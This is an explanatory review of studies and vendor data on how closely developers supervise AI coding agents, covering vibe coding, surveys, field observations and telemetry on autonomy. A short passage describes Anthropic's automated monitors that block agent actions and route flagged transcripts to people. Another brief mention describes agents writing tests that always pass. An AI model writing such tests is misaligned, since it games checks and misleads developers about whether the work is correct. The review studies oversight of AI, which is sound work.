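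*The End of Code Review* argues instead that agents can replace most human inspection. Among other evidence, it cites the rise in the share of SWE-bench problems agents solve, from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. This is a good reason to expect fewer faults per change, and so to expect careful reading to be worth the effort less often. But SWE-bench counts a problem as solved when the code passes the project's tests, so it doesn't measure how much a human reviewer would add by finding what the tests miss.

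Comparing careful developers with careless ones wouldn't settle the question either, because the two groups may also differ in skill and task difficulty.

### How to test whether close supervision helps

METR's design would measure the effect of supervision if the researchers randomly assigned how closely the developer supervises the agent on each task. Every task would use the same agent and model. Under close supervision, the developer might approve a plan, give the agent one or two steps at a time, and read each diff before going on. Under light supervision, she might give the agent the whole task, let it finish, then run the tests and try out the program without reading the code. Each developer would do some tasks each way, so differences in skill would largely cancel out.

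Researchers would need to count all the time developers spend on a task, including later repairs. Independent reviewers could look for faults in each change before it reached users, without knowing how closely the developer had supervised it. Some months later, the researchers could ask developers to modify the code without an agent, to see how well they understood it.

Such a trial would have to be large to detect a difference in serious faults. If 10% of lightly supervised changes and 5% of closely supervised ones had a serious fault, the researchers would need about 870 tasks, three and a half times as many as METR used, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if some developers made far more mistakes than others. Models might also change before the trial ended.

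Developers might not follow their instructions. Someone who usually reads every diff may find it hard to accept unread code in a project she maintains, and developers who never read diffs may only skim them. Screen recordings would show how much the two conditions differed in practice. The researchers could also add a third condition in which developers decide how closely to supervise each task. If developers did better in this condition than under either fixed rule, the benefit would come from knowing when to supervise closely.

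A smaller experiment could measure how many faults developers catch. Researchers would plant known faults in agent-written changes, much as mutation testing does, and randomly assign developers to read the diff, try out the program or do both. This would show which faults developers find with each kind of check and how long each takes, without waiting for real faults to appear.

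## Why professional developers say they keep control

There is little evidence that close supervision improves results, so it matters whether developers' reasons for it are sound. Huang and colleagues suggest four reasons, and developers in several studies add others, such as having to answer for the code and not wanting to lose their skills. Employer rules and habit may also explain some of what developers do.

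### What developers want from agents

Huang and colleagues asked their 99 survey respondents what they had prioritised when using an agent. Sixty-seven named a quality of the software, especially correctness or readability, and 37 mentioned something else, such as productivity, with some giving both kinds of answer. One respondent complained that most agents write "messy and unnecessarily long code" unless they are given enough instructions.

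The figure of 67 may be a little high, because respondents had just answered a question about their general priorities in software development, which could have prompted them to think about quality. Four of the 13 observed developers mentioned qualities such as correctness and maintainability without being asked.

Respondents also rated how much they enjoyed developing software with agents compared with working without them, from 1 (extremely displeased) to 6 (extremely pleased). The average was 5.11, which makes it unlikely that developers supervise agents because they dislike them. The researchers acknowledge that the survey is less suitable for measuring feelings because it recruited enthusiasts. But the observed developers were positive too, although the researchers describe them as having adopted AI tools because of workplace requirements. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% said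 agents made coding more enjoyable.

One of Huang and colleagues' respondents called agents "amazing as long as you are the driver". The researchers likewise conclude that developers enjoy using agents as long as they stay in control. The ratings can't confirm that this enjoyment depends on control, since nobody measured how much the same developers enjoyed using agents when they had less control.

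### The four reasons

Huang and colleagues give these reasons why experienced developers avoid vibe coding:

1. They value principles of software engineering that are hard to instil in agents.
2. They work on production software with real stakeholders.
3. Familiar code with fixed requirements leaves little room for exploration, and an agent that lacks the developer's knowledge needs frustrating rounds of correction.
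4. When an agent's solution fails in an unfamiliar area, the repair can take a long time.

This list is the researchers' interpretation. The survey had no question about why people supervised agents, and the researchers give a count only for the first reason (six observed developers).

Principles take judgment to apply. A developer can easily put "Don't repeat code" in an instruction file, but the agent still has to recognise that the shop's website already has a function that does what it is about to write. Agents also break some of the rules they are given, as the *Harness-IF* tests showed. People do too, so this is a reason to review agents' code at least as carefully as a colleague's, but not necessarily more carefully.

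The observations allow a rough test of the second reason. All five developers who worked on production software read every change, but so did four of the seven others whose agents wrote code, including one who was building a card game. Having real users may well make developers careful, but some developers are careful even when they have none.

The third reason is weaker than it seems, because fixed requirements also make a task easier to delegate to an agent. Survey respondents strongly favoured using agents to follow a well-defined plan. The stronger part of the argument is that agents lack context. One respondent's agent focused on details of the code, missed the context, and changed far more than necessary.

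The three developers who didn't necessarily read the agent's code were all working outside their field. This suggests that slow repairs weren't the main concern, since developers worried about them should supervise most closely where they know least. The three hadn't given up control, but they may have lacked the knowledge to exercise more of it.

The third reason applies to familiar code and the fourth to unfamiliar code, so together they justify keeping control of almost everything. These two reasons therefore can't explain why a developer supervises one task more closely than another.

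### Answering for the code and maintaining it

One of Huang and colleagues' respondents reviewed agents' work independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". The junior and senior engineers interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) also considered themselves responsible for code that AI had written. One junior described the discomfort of submitting code without understanding it: "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works". The interviews, held in the summer of 2025, included ten juniors with at most a year of full-time experience and ten seniors with at least five years. The juniors also spent up to 30 minutes using Cursor to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar web application, and five of the seniors later reviewed their code and prompts.

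Professionals in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly reported that they knew less about generated code and had less control over the changes AI made, but were still responsible for the software.

Developers who are responsible for code have a reason to want confidence in it, but not necessarily to read it. The shop's developer is responsible for the phone-number field whether she reads the diff or relies on tests, so she could reasonably choose the quickest check she trusts. Feeling responsible also doesn't always lead to careful checking. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

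Maintenance gives developers a more direct reason to understand the code. One observed developer warned that people who don't know what they are doing can use agents to produce something that seems to work but is "kind of a nightmare to maintain". A senior engineer in Feng and colleagues' study saw juniors accept an agent's output once it passed the tests, without thinking about maintenance. If agents can maintain code reliably, code that people find hard to read is less of a problem, at least until an agent gets stuck and a developer has to take over a program she doesn't understand.

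### Keeping skills and protecting confidential information

Four of the ten juniors worried about losing their ability to think critically. Another said of handing work to an agent, "I might be faster this time but I might not be faster next time". The juniors' average confidence in their ability to code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 after the debugging task. Half an hour with an agent can't have taken away much skill, and only five of the ten fixed all three bugs, so the difficulty of the task may have lowered their confidence as much as using the agent did.

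This is a better argument for writing code than for supervising an agent. Reading a diff gives developers practice at judging code, but not at working out a solution from scratch. Some respondents told Wu and colleagues that they sometimes worked without an agent to practise a skill, which follows the argument more directly than delegating the task and reading the result.

Protecting confidential information is a reason to restrict what the agent can read, since reading the diff doesn't protect it. A senior engineer at a financial technology company listed social security and credit card numbers among the data to keep away from AI. Six of Feng and colleagues' 20 participants described rules against sharing confidential data with outside services, and seven could use only tools their company had approved.

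### Which reasons better models would weaken

| Reason for control | What a better model could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering principles | It could follow a project's conventions with less correction | Someone has to choose when two principles conflict |
| Real users | Harmful faults could become rarer | A fault in a payment system would still be expensive |
| Missing context | It could find more in the code and ask better questions | Some facts exist only in people's heads |
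| Slow repairs in unfamiliar areas | It could fail less and repair more of its own mistakes | The developer would still struggle with failures it couldn't repair |
| Future maintenance | It could maintain the code itself | Someone has to take over if it can't |
| Accountability | The developer could reach the same confidence with less checking | A person or company still answers for the result |
| Skills and understanding | Little, and it could make the problem worse | Developers lose practice at whatever they stop doing |
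| Confidential information | Little | The company still has to control where its data goes |

Maintaining skills may become a stronger reason for developers to keep control as agents improve. Wu and colleagues cite Bainbridge's observation that when a system rarely fails, people get less practice at catching the failures that remain.

Huang and colleagues expect better tools to reduce the need for line-by-line review, but they expect production software to still need human supervision. Accountability only partly supports the second expectation, because it doesn't determine how much a person has to check. For example, developers are already accountable for the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their source code, but they never read those instructions because compilers rarely make mistakes.

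The comparison has a limit, because source code specifies what a program should do far more precisely than a prompt does. An agent that never made a programming error would still have to guess whether the phone number should be optional if nobody had told it. Developers could therefore have good reason to keep deciding what gets built, and checking that the result matches, long after they stop reading the code.

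### Employer rules, identity and habit

Developers may also have motives they are less likely to mention, and employers make some of the decisions. Feng and colleagues conclude that company policy limits how engineers share work with AI before personal preference plays a part. Three senior engineers said their companies didn't allow agents, while 16 of the 20 participants said their companies encouraged using AI, and three had to use particular tools regularly.

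These accounts clearly show that employers influence which tools and data engineers use. They are weaker evidence that policy matters more than preference, because the researchers couldn't see how the same engineer would behave under different rules. Huang and colleagues also observed some developers reading every change in projects outside work, which company policy can't explain.

Pressure from employers may even reduce control. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents said AI was creating more work than it saved, but "we are very pressured to use it". Respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were slightly more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.21).

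Professional identity could make developers reluctant to give up control. Conffab's *How AI Is Redefining Software Engineering with Annie Vella, Distinguished Engineer* (2025) quotes Vella, an engineer, who wrote that many engineers "found our identity in building things" and not in overseeing them. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers felt less in control of their code and reached deep focus less often when programming with AI. The perceived differences between working with and without AI were larger among more experienced engineers, whose identity may be more tied to the older way of working.

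Junior developers have their own reasons to care about control. Two juniors in Feng and colleagues' study still felt a sense of accomplishment if they had been involved in the design, and one had felt "like a fraud" after using Cursor at a programming competition. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) describes interviews with 11 engineers at a large software organisation. Juniors and seniors there felt different effects of AI on their competence, autonomy and relationships with other engineers.

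Identity probably explains why developers keep certain tasks for themselves better than it explains why they check the agent's work on the rest. Someone who wants to build things would rather write code than supervise an agent, yet Huang and colleagues' respondents mostly enjoyed working with agents. One senior engineer recommended having AI write the tests if you don't like writing them, and continuing to style web pages yourself if you find that fun.

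Habit may explain more of the checking. Professionals reviewed and tested code long before agents existed, and may simply have continued. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that many careful code reviewers pay less attention to agents' actions, since code review is an established routine and approving an agent's commands is new. Accountability should make developers careful about both, because they would have to answer for a deleted database as well as for a bug. However, fatigue from repeated approval requests could also explain the finding. Habit isn't necessarily a bad reason to check code, since teams presumably adopted these routines because they caught mistakes.

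Some developers may also give researchers answers that sound responsible, but many admitted to less careful habits. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said they skim logs and trust test results, and developers told Wu and colleagues that they approve code they don't fully understand. People who only wanted to look careful probably wouldn't volunteer this. Their concern for quality is probably sincere, but it describes their aims better than their daily practice.

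### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one category. They took three of the category names from a respondent who wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible".

| What developers want | Answers | Example for the phone-number field |
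|---|---|---|
| Reliable: the agent gets the work right and fits it to the project | 115 (66%) | It uses the form library the site already has |
| Observable: it shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing | 61 (35%) | A log lists every file it read and every command it ran |
| Bounded: it works within permissions and limits on sensitive data | 60 (34%) | It can change the test database but can't reach the live one |
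| Reversible: people can limit or undo the damage from a mistake | 34 (19%) | The tool saves a copy of the customer table before the agent adds a column |

The same respondent wanted it to be "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure". For the shop, keeping the agent out of the live database would make a failure smaller, and the log would make it easier to notice. If the agent had to change live data, the developer could recover the customers' details from the saved copy.

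In all, 104 answers (59%) asked for at least one of three properties: limits, visibility or a way to undo mistakes. Reliability was still the most common request, appearing in 115 answers. At least 44 of those must also have asked for one or more of the three properties, because only 71 answers mentioned none of them.

Respondents could also name one thing they would fix or add to their agents. Among the 90 who answered both this question and the one about autonomy, 32% asked for bounded agents in the autonomy question and 12% in the improvement question. The figures for observable agents were 28% and 14%, while those for reliability were similar (64% and 61%). Part of the difference may arise because the improvement question allowed only one answer, but it also makes sense that people think more about limits when they imagine leaving an agent alone.

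It is less certain that developers would grant more autonomy if they got the safeguards and visibility they asked for. Those who already used safeguards, such as restricting an agent's access, didn't report giving agents more autonomy than others did. Existing safeguards may be too crude to reassure developers. Cautious developers may also be more likely both to add safeguards and to limit autonomy, which would hide any reassuring effect. Logging every file and command for visibility helps only if someone reads the log.

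## How vibe coding differs from professional practice

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term "vibe coding" in a post on 2 February 2025. He described barely touching the keyboard, accepting every change without reading the diff, and pasting in error messages without comment, which usually solved the problem. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension, but he had "throwaway weekend projects" in mind. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) point out in *Vibe Coding: Programming through Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* that the post is only 185 words long. It leaves unclear, for example, whether someone who edits a line by hand is still vibe coding.

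### How the term came to cover more

Other people soon used the term more loosely. Osmani's *Vibe Coding: Revolution or Reckless Abandon?* quotes a developer who compares vibe coding to pair programming and doesn't think it means handing over control. The essay also gives the strict definition, which is building software with a language model without reviewing the code. The contents page in IT Revolution's *VIBE Full Excerpt Part 1* (2025) uses "vibe coding" for work much larger than a weekend project, listing under it a case study of 700 developers at Adidas.

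*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review, found six meanings of "vibe coding" in the 239 sources it used for definitions. Many sources describe working by intuition, with little explicit planning. Fewer use the term for agents working under human supervision, AI assistance in general, or software made by people without programming training.

Some developers now call supervised work with agents "agentic engineering" to distinguish it from vibe coding. But The Adaptavist Group's *83% of developers are vibe coding, but call for more governance* (2026), a press release about a survey, uses the same phrase for an approach more autonomous than vibe coding. A developer who claims to do agentic engineering could therefore mean either more supervision than in vibe coding or less.

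Most of these uses of "vibe coding" depend on one of three tests: whether the developer reads the code, whether she plans the work, or whether an agent writes most of the code. The tests can give different results for the same task. Suppose the shop's developer writes a three-step plan for the phone-number field, has the agent write all the code, and tries out the form without opening the diff. She is vibe coding by the first and third tests but not by the second.

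### Who the studies of vibe coding looked at

Sarkar and Drosos analysed videos of developers at work. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses video analysis of developers at work. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) draws on online discussions and interviews with people who vibe code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) uses blogs, articles and other writing by or about practitioners.

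| Study | Material | What counted as vibe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Drosos | Five videos by four experienced developers, about 8.5 hours | Whatever the developers themselves called vibe coding |
| Chou and colleagues | Seven live or lightly edited coding sessions (about 16 hours, 254 prompts) and 13 opinion videos | Building software mainly by prompting |
| Pimenova and colleagues | 46 Reddit threads, 88 LinkedIn posts and 11 interviews | Whatever the posters and interviewees meant by it |
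| Fawzy and colleagues | 101 practitioner sources, with 518 separate accounts | Prompting with minimal review of the code |

The selection rules affect the results a good deal. Sarkar and Drosos preferred serious projects to toy ones, so their developers probably had more reason to be careful. Fawzy and colleagues excluded accounts of experienced developers who kept critical oversight and didn't skip checks. Neither study can show how common it is to read the code, because the first favours developers who do and the second excludes many of them.

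### What vibe coders read and when they take over

All four developers in Sarkar and Drosos's study reviewed code often, but quickly. They looked at the size and colours of the diff, the names of functions and the agent's comments, and read more closely only when something caught their eye. Judging code this quickly takes expertise. One developer accepted a large number of changes within two seconds because he could tell at once that they were what he wanted.

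The developers also edited by hand when a change was too small to be worth a prompt, when the agent's code was nearly right, or when something broke and they could find the cause faster themselves. One, however, refused to fix an error himself because he wanted to stick to Karpathy's description of vibe coding. Another said she would review her changes before putting them on her website, and a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding". The viewer was right by the strict definition, and much of what Sarkar and Drosos recorded was ordinary programming with an agent.

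Chou and colleagues studied a more varied group. Four of the five professional programmers in their coding sessions read diffs or code, and neither of the two non-professionals did. One of the non-professionals, a streamer, never opened a file in almost five hours and pasted error messages into 43 of 79 prompts. When database operations interfered with one another, the streamer suggested adding delays, where a programmer would normally lock the shared data. A delay can make such a fault rarer, and so harder to find, without removing it.

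The one professional who never read the code was making a 3D game and admitted not knowing enough about game engines to instruct the agent properly. Huang and colleagues similarly saw developers leave code unread on unfamiliar tasks, but seven people are too few to establish more than a similarity.

Some professionals were selective about what they checked. One checked the code after 28 of 54 prompts. Another didn't care whether the agent's page styling followed good practice, but carefully worded a prompt to keep the agent from writing tests that always pass.

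People do not always describe their habits accurately on camera. One streamer announced that he was accepting everything without reading it, yet the researchers recorded him reading code and rejecting a change. They suspect some of this trust was a performance for the audience. Videos may therefore make vibe coding look more careless than it is in private, at least among professionals.

### Repeated prompts and waiting

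Someone who can't diagnose a fault can still ask again, and because a model's output varies, the next attempt may work. Chou and colleagues call this "rolling the dice". For two of their seven streamers, one of them a professional, more than 40% of prompts were repeats by the researchers' definition. Huang and colleagues mention a non-professional in the same study who pasted in 31 error messages in a row. When something broke, most of Sarkar and Drosos's developers worked differently, often finding the likely cause with the browser's debugging tools and then telling the model what to fix.

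Waiting for the agent took up over 20% of the livestream time, according to Huang and colleagues' summary of the same study. Two long sessions account for about 60% of the recorded hours, so the figure may mostly describe two people. Developers who plan carefully and read every diff also have to wait for the model, but they can use some of that time to read the previous change. Someone who doesn't read code has less to do while waiting. Some of the vibe coders did other work or sent several prompts in parallel.

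### Flow and trust

Many of the people Pimenova and colleagues studied vibe code without reading the code because this puts them in a state of flow, or deep and seemingly effortless concentration. One interviewee with 46 years of programming experience said vibe coding had brought back the joy of programming after years of struggling with incompatible libraries.

Trust in the AI helps developers maintain flow because they don't have to stop and check its work. The researchers describe a range of trust, from developers who make the design decisions and leave the implementation to the AI, to those who also let it make decisions about features and architecture. More trust can make the work more enjoyable, but it can also increase the risk of insecure or unmaintainable code. One Reddit user's 400-line program grew to 3,000 lines that neither the user nor the model could read any more.

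Vibe coders disagree about how to deal with mistakes in the generated code. One interviewee recommended reading the code line by line and testing it. Others think that goes against the idea of vibe coding. Some ask a model to audit the code, which avoids interrupting their work but relies on the same kind of system that made the mistakes. The researchers deliberately didn't count how many people held each view.

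Except on reading the code, much of vibe coders' advice would be familiar to the professionals in other studies. They recommend planning first, breaking tasks into small steps, writing tests, keeping rules in a file and using version control. Chou and colleagues also saw people rely on undo, small changes, tests and linters. Using these methods is therefore poor evidence that a developer isn't vibe coding.

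Fawzy and colleagues found much less checking. Of 132 quoted accounts of how people checked quality, 36% described skipping the checks, 18% described trusting the code without validation, and 10% described leaving the checks to the AI. Another 29% described testing or editing by hand. One article could supply several quotations, so these are not shares of people. The paper later presents the 29% as a share of experienced developers, but the 132 accounts include other users too. The 29% is still fairly high for a review that excluded experienced developers who kept close oversight.

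### Testing the claim that professionals don't vibe code

Huang and colleagues report as their main finding that professional developers do not vibe code, but their observations support this only under some definitions of vibe coding.

| Test for vibe coding | Observed developers who meet it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| They don't read the agent's code | Up to 3 of 13 | Three didn't necessarily read it, nine reviewed every change, and one used no agent-written code |
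| They leave the design to the agent | 0 of 11 | All 11 who had a new feature to design wrote or revised the plan, and the other two were debugging |
| An agent writes code for them | 12 of 13 | One made the changes himself |

The three developers who didn't necessarily read the code let the agents drive the implementation, in the researchers' words, but they kept control by other means. Unlike Karpathy, none of them accepted everything, and the one building a login system worked through a 70-step plan a few steps at a time.

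The paper concludes that experienced developers may not always read the code but don't let agents run completely autonomously, which is a more careful claim than its headline. The evidence supports this conclusion well for the people observed. The headline holds if vibe coding means giving up control over the design and the result, but not if it only means leaving code unread.

The survey tests the claim less directly, because the 99 respondents weren't asked whether they read the agent's code. One respondent thought a prototype of about 2,000 lines could be "vibe coded efficiently" but warned that agents' architectural decisions can cause trouble later, so this developer apparently accepts vibe coding only for some work. All 12 respondents who mentioned prototypes or small projects considered agents suitable for such work, though some presumably still read the code.

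These data better fit the narrower claim that experienced developers rarely vibe code on production software, since all five observed developers who worked on such software read every change. Huang and colleagues add that 75% of the open-source developers in METR's trial said they read every line of AI-generated code. They also cite Kam and colleagues, who found that production-level work with agents relies on traditional engineering skills, knowledge of the subject and agreement with stakeholders. That finding describes what the work requires, which professionals can still neglect.

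In the Adaptavist survey, 83% of 240 professional developers in the United States and Britain said they were vibe coding in some form. This doesn't necessarily contradict the narrower claim, because The Adaptavist Group defines vibe coding as relying heavily on AI-generated code and high-level prompts, and putting speed and intuition ahead of hands-on work and deep understanding. The definition doesn't require leaving code unread, so a developer could meet it and still have a colleague review every change.

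In the survey, 11% of respondents said they always deploy AI-generated code without human review, and 30% said they do so at least some of the time. The press release doesn't make clear whether the 30% includes the 11%. Even if the two groups are separate, they total 41%, so at least 42% of respondents seem to be vibe coding by Adaptavist's definition without reporting that they ever deploy unreviewed code. The definition therefore probably explains most of the difference between the survey's 83% figure and the claim that "professionals don't vibe code".

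The 11% can't be explained that way. If the figure is roughly right, a minority of professionals regularly put AI-generated code into use that no person has reviewed. The release doesn't break the answers down by project, so some of this code may be for internal tools or demos. The source also calls for some caution, because Adaptavist provides services for work-management products such as monday.com and emphasises in the release that vibe coding has made developers appreciate project-management tools more. It gives few details about how it chose the respondents or worded the questions. The survey also came out about eight months after Huang and colleagues finished their fieldwork, and habits may have changed as agents improved.

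### Four projects on one scale

The difference depends on both the person and the task. The same developer may read one change closely and ignore the next, as the streamer who checked 28 of 54 prompts did. Many of Pimenova and colleagues' commenters vibe code tools for their own computers, while some warn against it where passwords or other people's data are involved. However, someone who can't read code has to leave it unread whatever the task, and Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave agents varied more with the person than with the type of activity.

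Vibe coding and professional practice are better seen as parts of a scale from giving in to the vibes to checking everything. How much a developer checks depends on the stakes of the project, and her expertise limits how carefully she can check. A single scale is still a simplification, because developers who plan carefully don't always read the code carefully. The developer with the 70-step login plan would be near the careful end for planning but near the vibes end for reading.

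The shop's developer might place four projects like this:

| Project | What she plans | What she reads | How she checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throwaway script that renames product photos | One sentence | Nothing | She runs it on a copy of the folder |
| A demo of a loyalty scheme, with invented customers | A list of screens | Little or nothing | She clicks through it |
| The phone-number field on the live sign-up form | The order of the steps and the files to change | At least the database change and the code that saves the number | She runs the tests and tries out the form |
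| A payment system | The rules for each case, such as refunds and split bills | Every line, with a colleague as second reviewer | She writes her own tests of the totals and makes trial payments |

These placements follow what developers say about stakes, but nobody has tested whether they are the best ones. A project's size is a poor guide to its placement. The photo script may be only 20 lines long, but it could overwrite the originals, so she runs it on a copy even though she doesn't care about the code. The scale also leaves out permissions, which developers set separately. For instance, the streamer who never opened a file also let the agent run commands without asking.

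Projects can also move along the scale after the code is written. Sarkar and Drosos found that vibe coding makes prototyping and production harder to tell apart because a working program appears so early. One developer in their study was building a website to help international students apply for jobs. He said it didn't need to be production-ready, but it had user accounts, file uploads and card payments, and he planned to make money from it. Similarly, the shop's owner might like the loyalty demo so much that she wants real customers to use it next week. The developer would then have to read and test code that was reasonable to ignore in a demo, or have it rewritten.

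## Vendors' autonomy figures compared with field observations

The main field studies each covered between 17 and about 200 people. Companies that sell coding agents can see millions of sessions through telemetry, the usage records their tools collect automatically. Some of their figures suggest that developers now hand over far more to agents than participants in the field studies did. But the companies count minutes, approvals, decisions or lines of code, none of which is quite the same as control.

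### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, attracts more attention. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

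In January, about one turn in 1,000 lasted 45 minutes or more, and about half ended within 45 seconds. Durations at nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so the typical turn didn't get longer.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a similar pattern in Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software for tracking engineering work.

| Length of turn | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research |
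|---|---|---|
| Median | About 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| 95th percentile | | 8 minutes |
| 99th percentile | | 27 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 94 minutes |

Long turns are rare, but they take up a lot of the agents' time. If a million turns followed Jellyfish's distribution of turn lengths, the longest 1% would last at least 270,000 minutes in total, and the shortest half would last at most 500,000 minutes.

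The length of a turn is a poor measure of how much freedom the agent has. Jellyfish Research describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish. Faster models also shorten turns, even when developers delegate the same work. The 99.9th percentile of turn length fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because its user base doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

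Jellyfish Research also tried to measure supervision, which it defines as the share of a turn in which a person is actively involved. It classed turns with a share of 30% or less as low supervision. These made up 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. But it describes low supervision as the person barely typing, so an hour-long turn in which a developer silently read every edit would presumably count as low supervision. Turn length also explains part of the difference, since two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one.

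### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise the agent: new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

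The 9% is a rate per turn, so the chance of an interruption in a whole session depends on how many turns it has. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) puts a typical session at about four turns. If turns were independent, a session of that length would have a 31% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.91⁴), and a session of 20 turns would have an 85% chance (1 − 0.91²⁰). Interruptions probably cluster when a task goes badly, which would make the actual share of sessions with at least one interruption lower than these estimates.

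Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the figures allow others:

- With approval requests on, a developer can stop the agent by refusing an action. With auto-approval, she has to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals.
- Both rates are averages over many people. The users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt.
- The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

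Many interruptions aren't corrections, either. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns. But developers can also object after the agent has stopped. In the *SWE-chat* logs, users did this far more often than they interrupted, so counting interruptions misses most corrections.

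Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. A short turn can therefore mean that the agent handed a decision back to the developer, which is what many of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

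### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's second report covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. For the phone-number field, deciding whether the number is optional would be planning, and deciding where to put the code that checks it would be execution.

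Claude's 30% share of planning decisions is the company figure closest to what the field researchers mean by control. It fits Huang and colleagues' finding that all 11 developers who had a new feature to design controlled its design. But the method gives every decision the same weight, so the decisions Claude made could be trivial or could include one that later causes trouble. The transcripts also don't show whether the user read a diff before accepting it.

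Claude took about 12 actions per prompt when the user seemed to be an expert, compared with five for novices. "Expert" here refers to knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing how to program.

This is consistent with working in small steps, because one step can take many actions. To add a database column, an agent might search the project, read three files, edit two and run the tests. Huang and colleagues' median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt and could easily have set off a dozen actions with each step.

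Sessions whose users were rated as having at least intermediate expertise also reached "verified success" 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests. Knowledgeable direction could explain the difference, but so could the way expertise was rated. The model rated it from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could have made the user look more expert.

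### Shares of code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Fortune (2026) gives lower figures for other companies, such as about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. The Microsoft figure is too old to compare with Anthropic's. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* that classified about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub as AI-written.

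These shares measure how much of the code AI wrote, so a share above 80% is compatible with close control by the developer. Suppose the shop's developer plans the phone-number field, reads all 60 lines that the agent writes, rejects 20 and has the agent redo them. The result is 100% AI-written, just as it would be if she had accepted everything unread. Most of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had agents write their code and still read every change.

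In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers read all of it at the same speed as before, an hour of daily reading would become eight. Unless they have become much faster at reading code, some of it must be getting less human attention per line. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

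### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI does most of a task itself from a general instruction, under a person's supervision. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.

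Supervision is therefore part of the definition of "leads", though the definition doesn't specify how closely a person must supervise. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude leads leaves more than 64% at AL3, so by Anthropic's own measure, close human direction was still much more common than AI-led work. The company built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

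The same announcement describes automated monitoring of agents, which the field studies barely cover. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion it analysed that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. At this scale, people mostly set the rules for the monitors and handle the exceptions.

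According to an OpenAI figure reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks done by the company's agents still needed human intervention. The figure doesn't measure how much people contributed, because a task with one brief correction would count the same as a task with ten. But it is evidence that long tasks still often involve people, even at a company with early access to its own models.

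### METR's time horizon and the claim of unused autonomy

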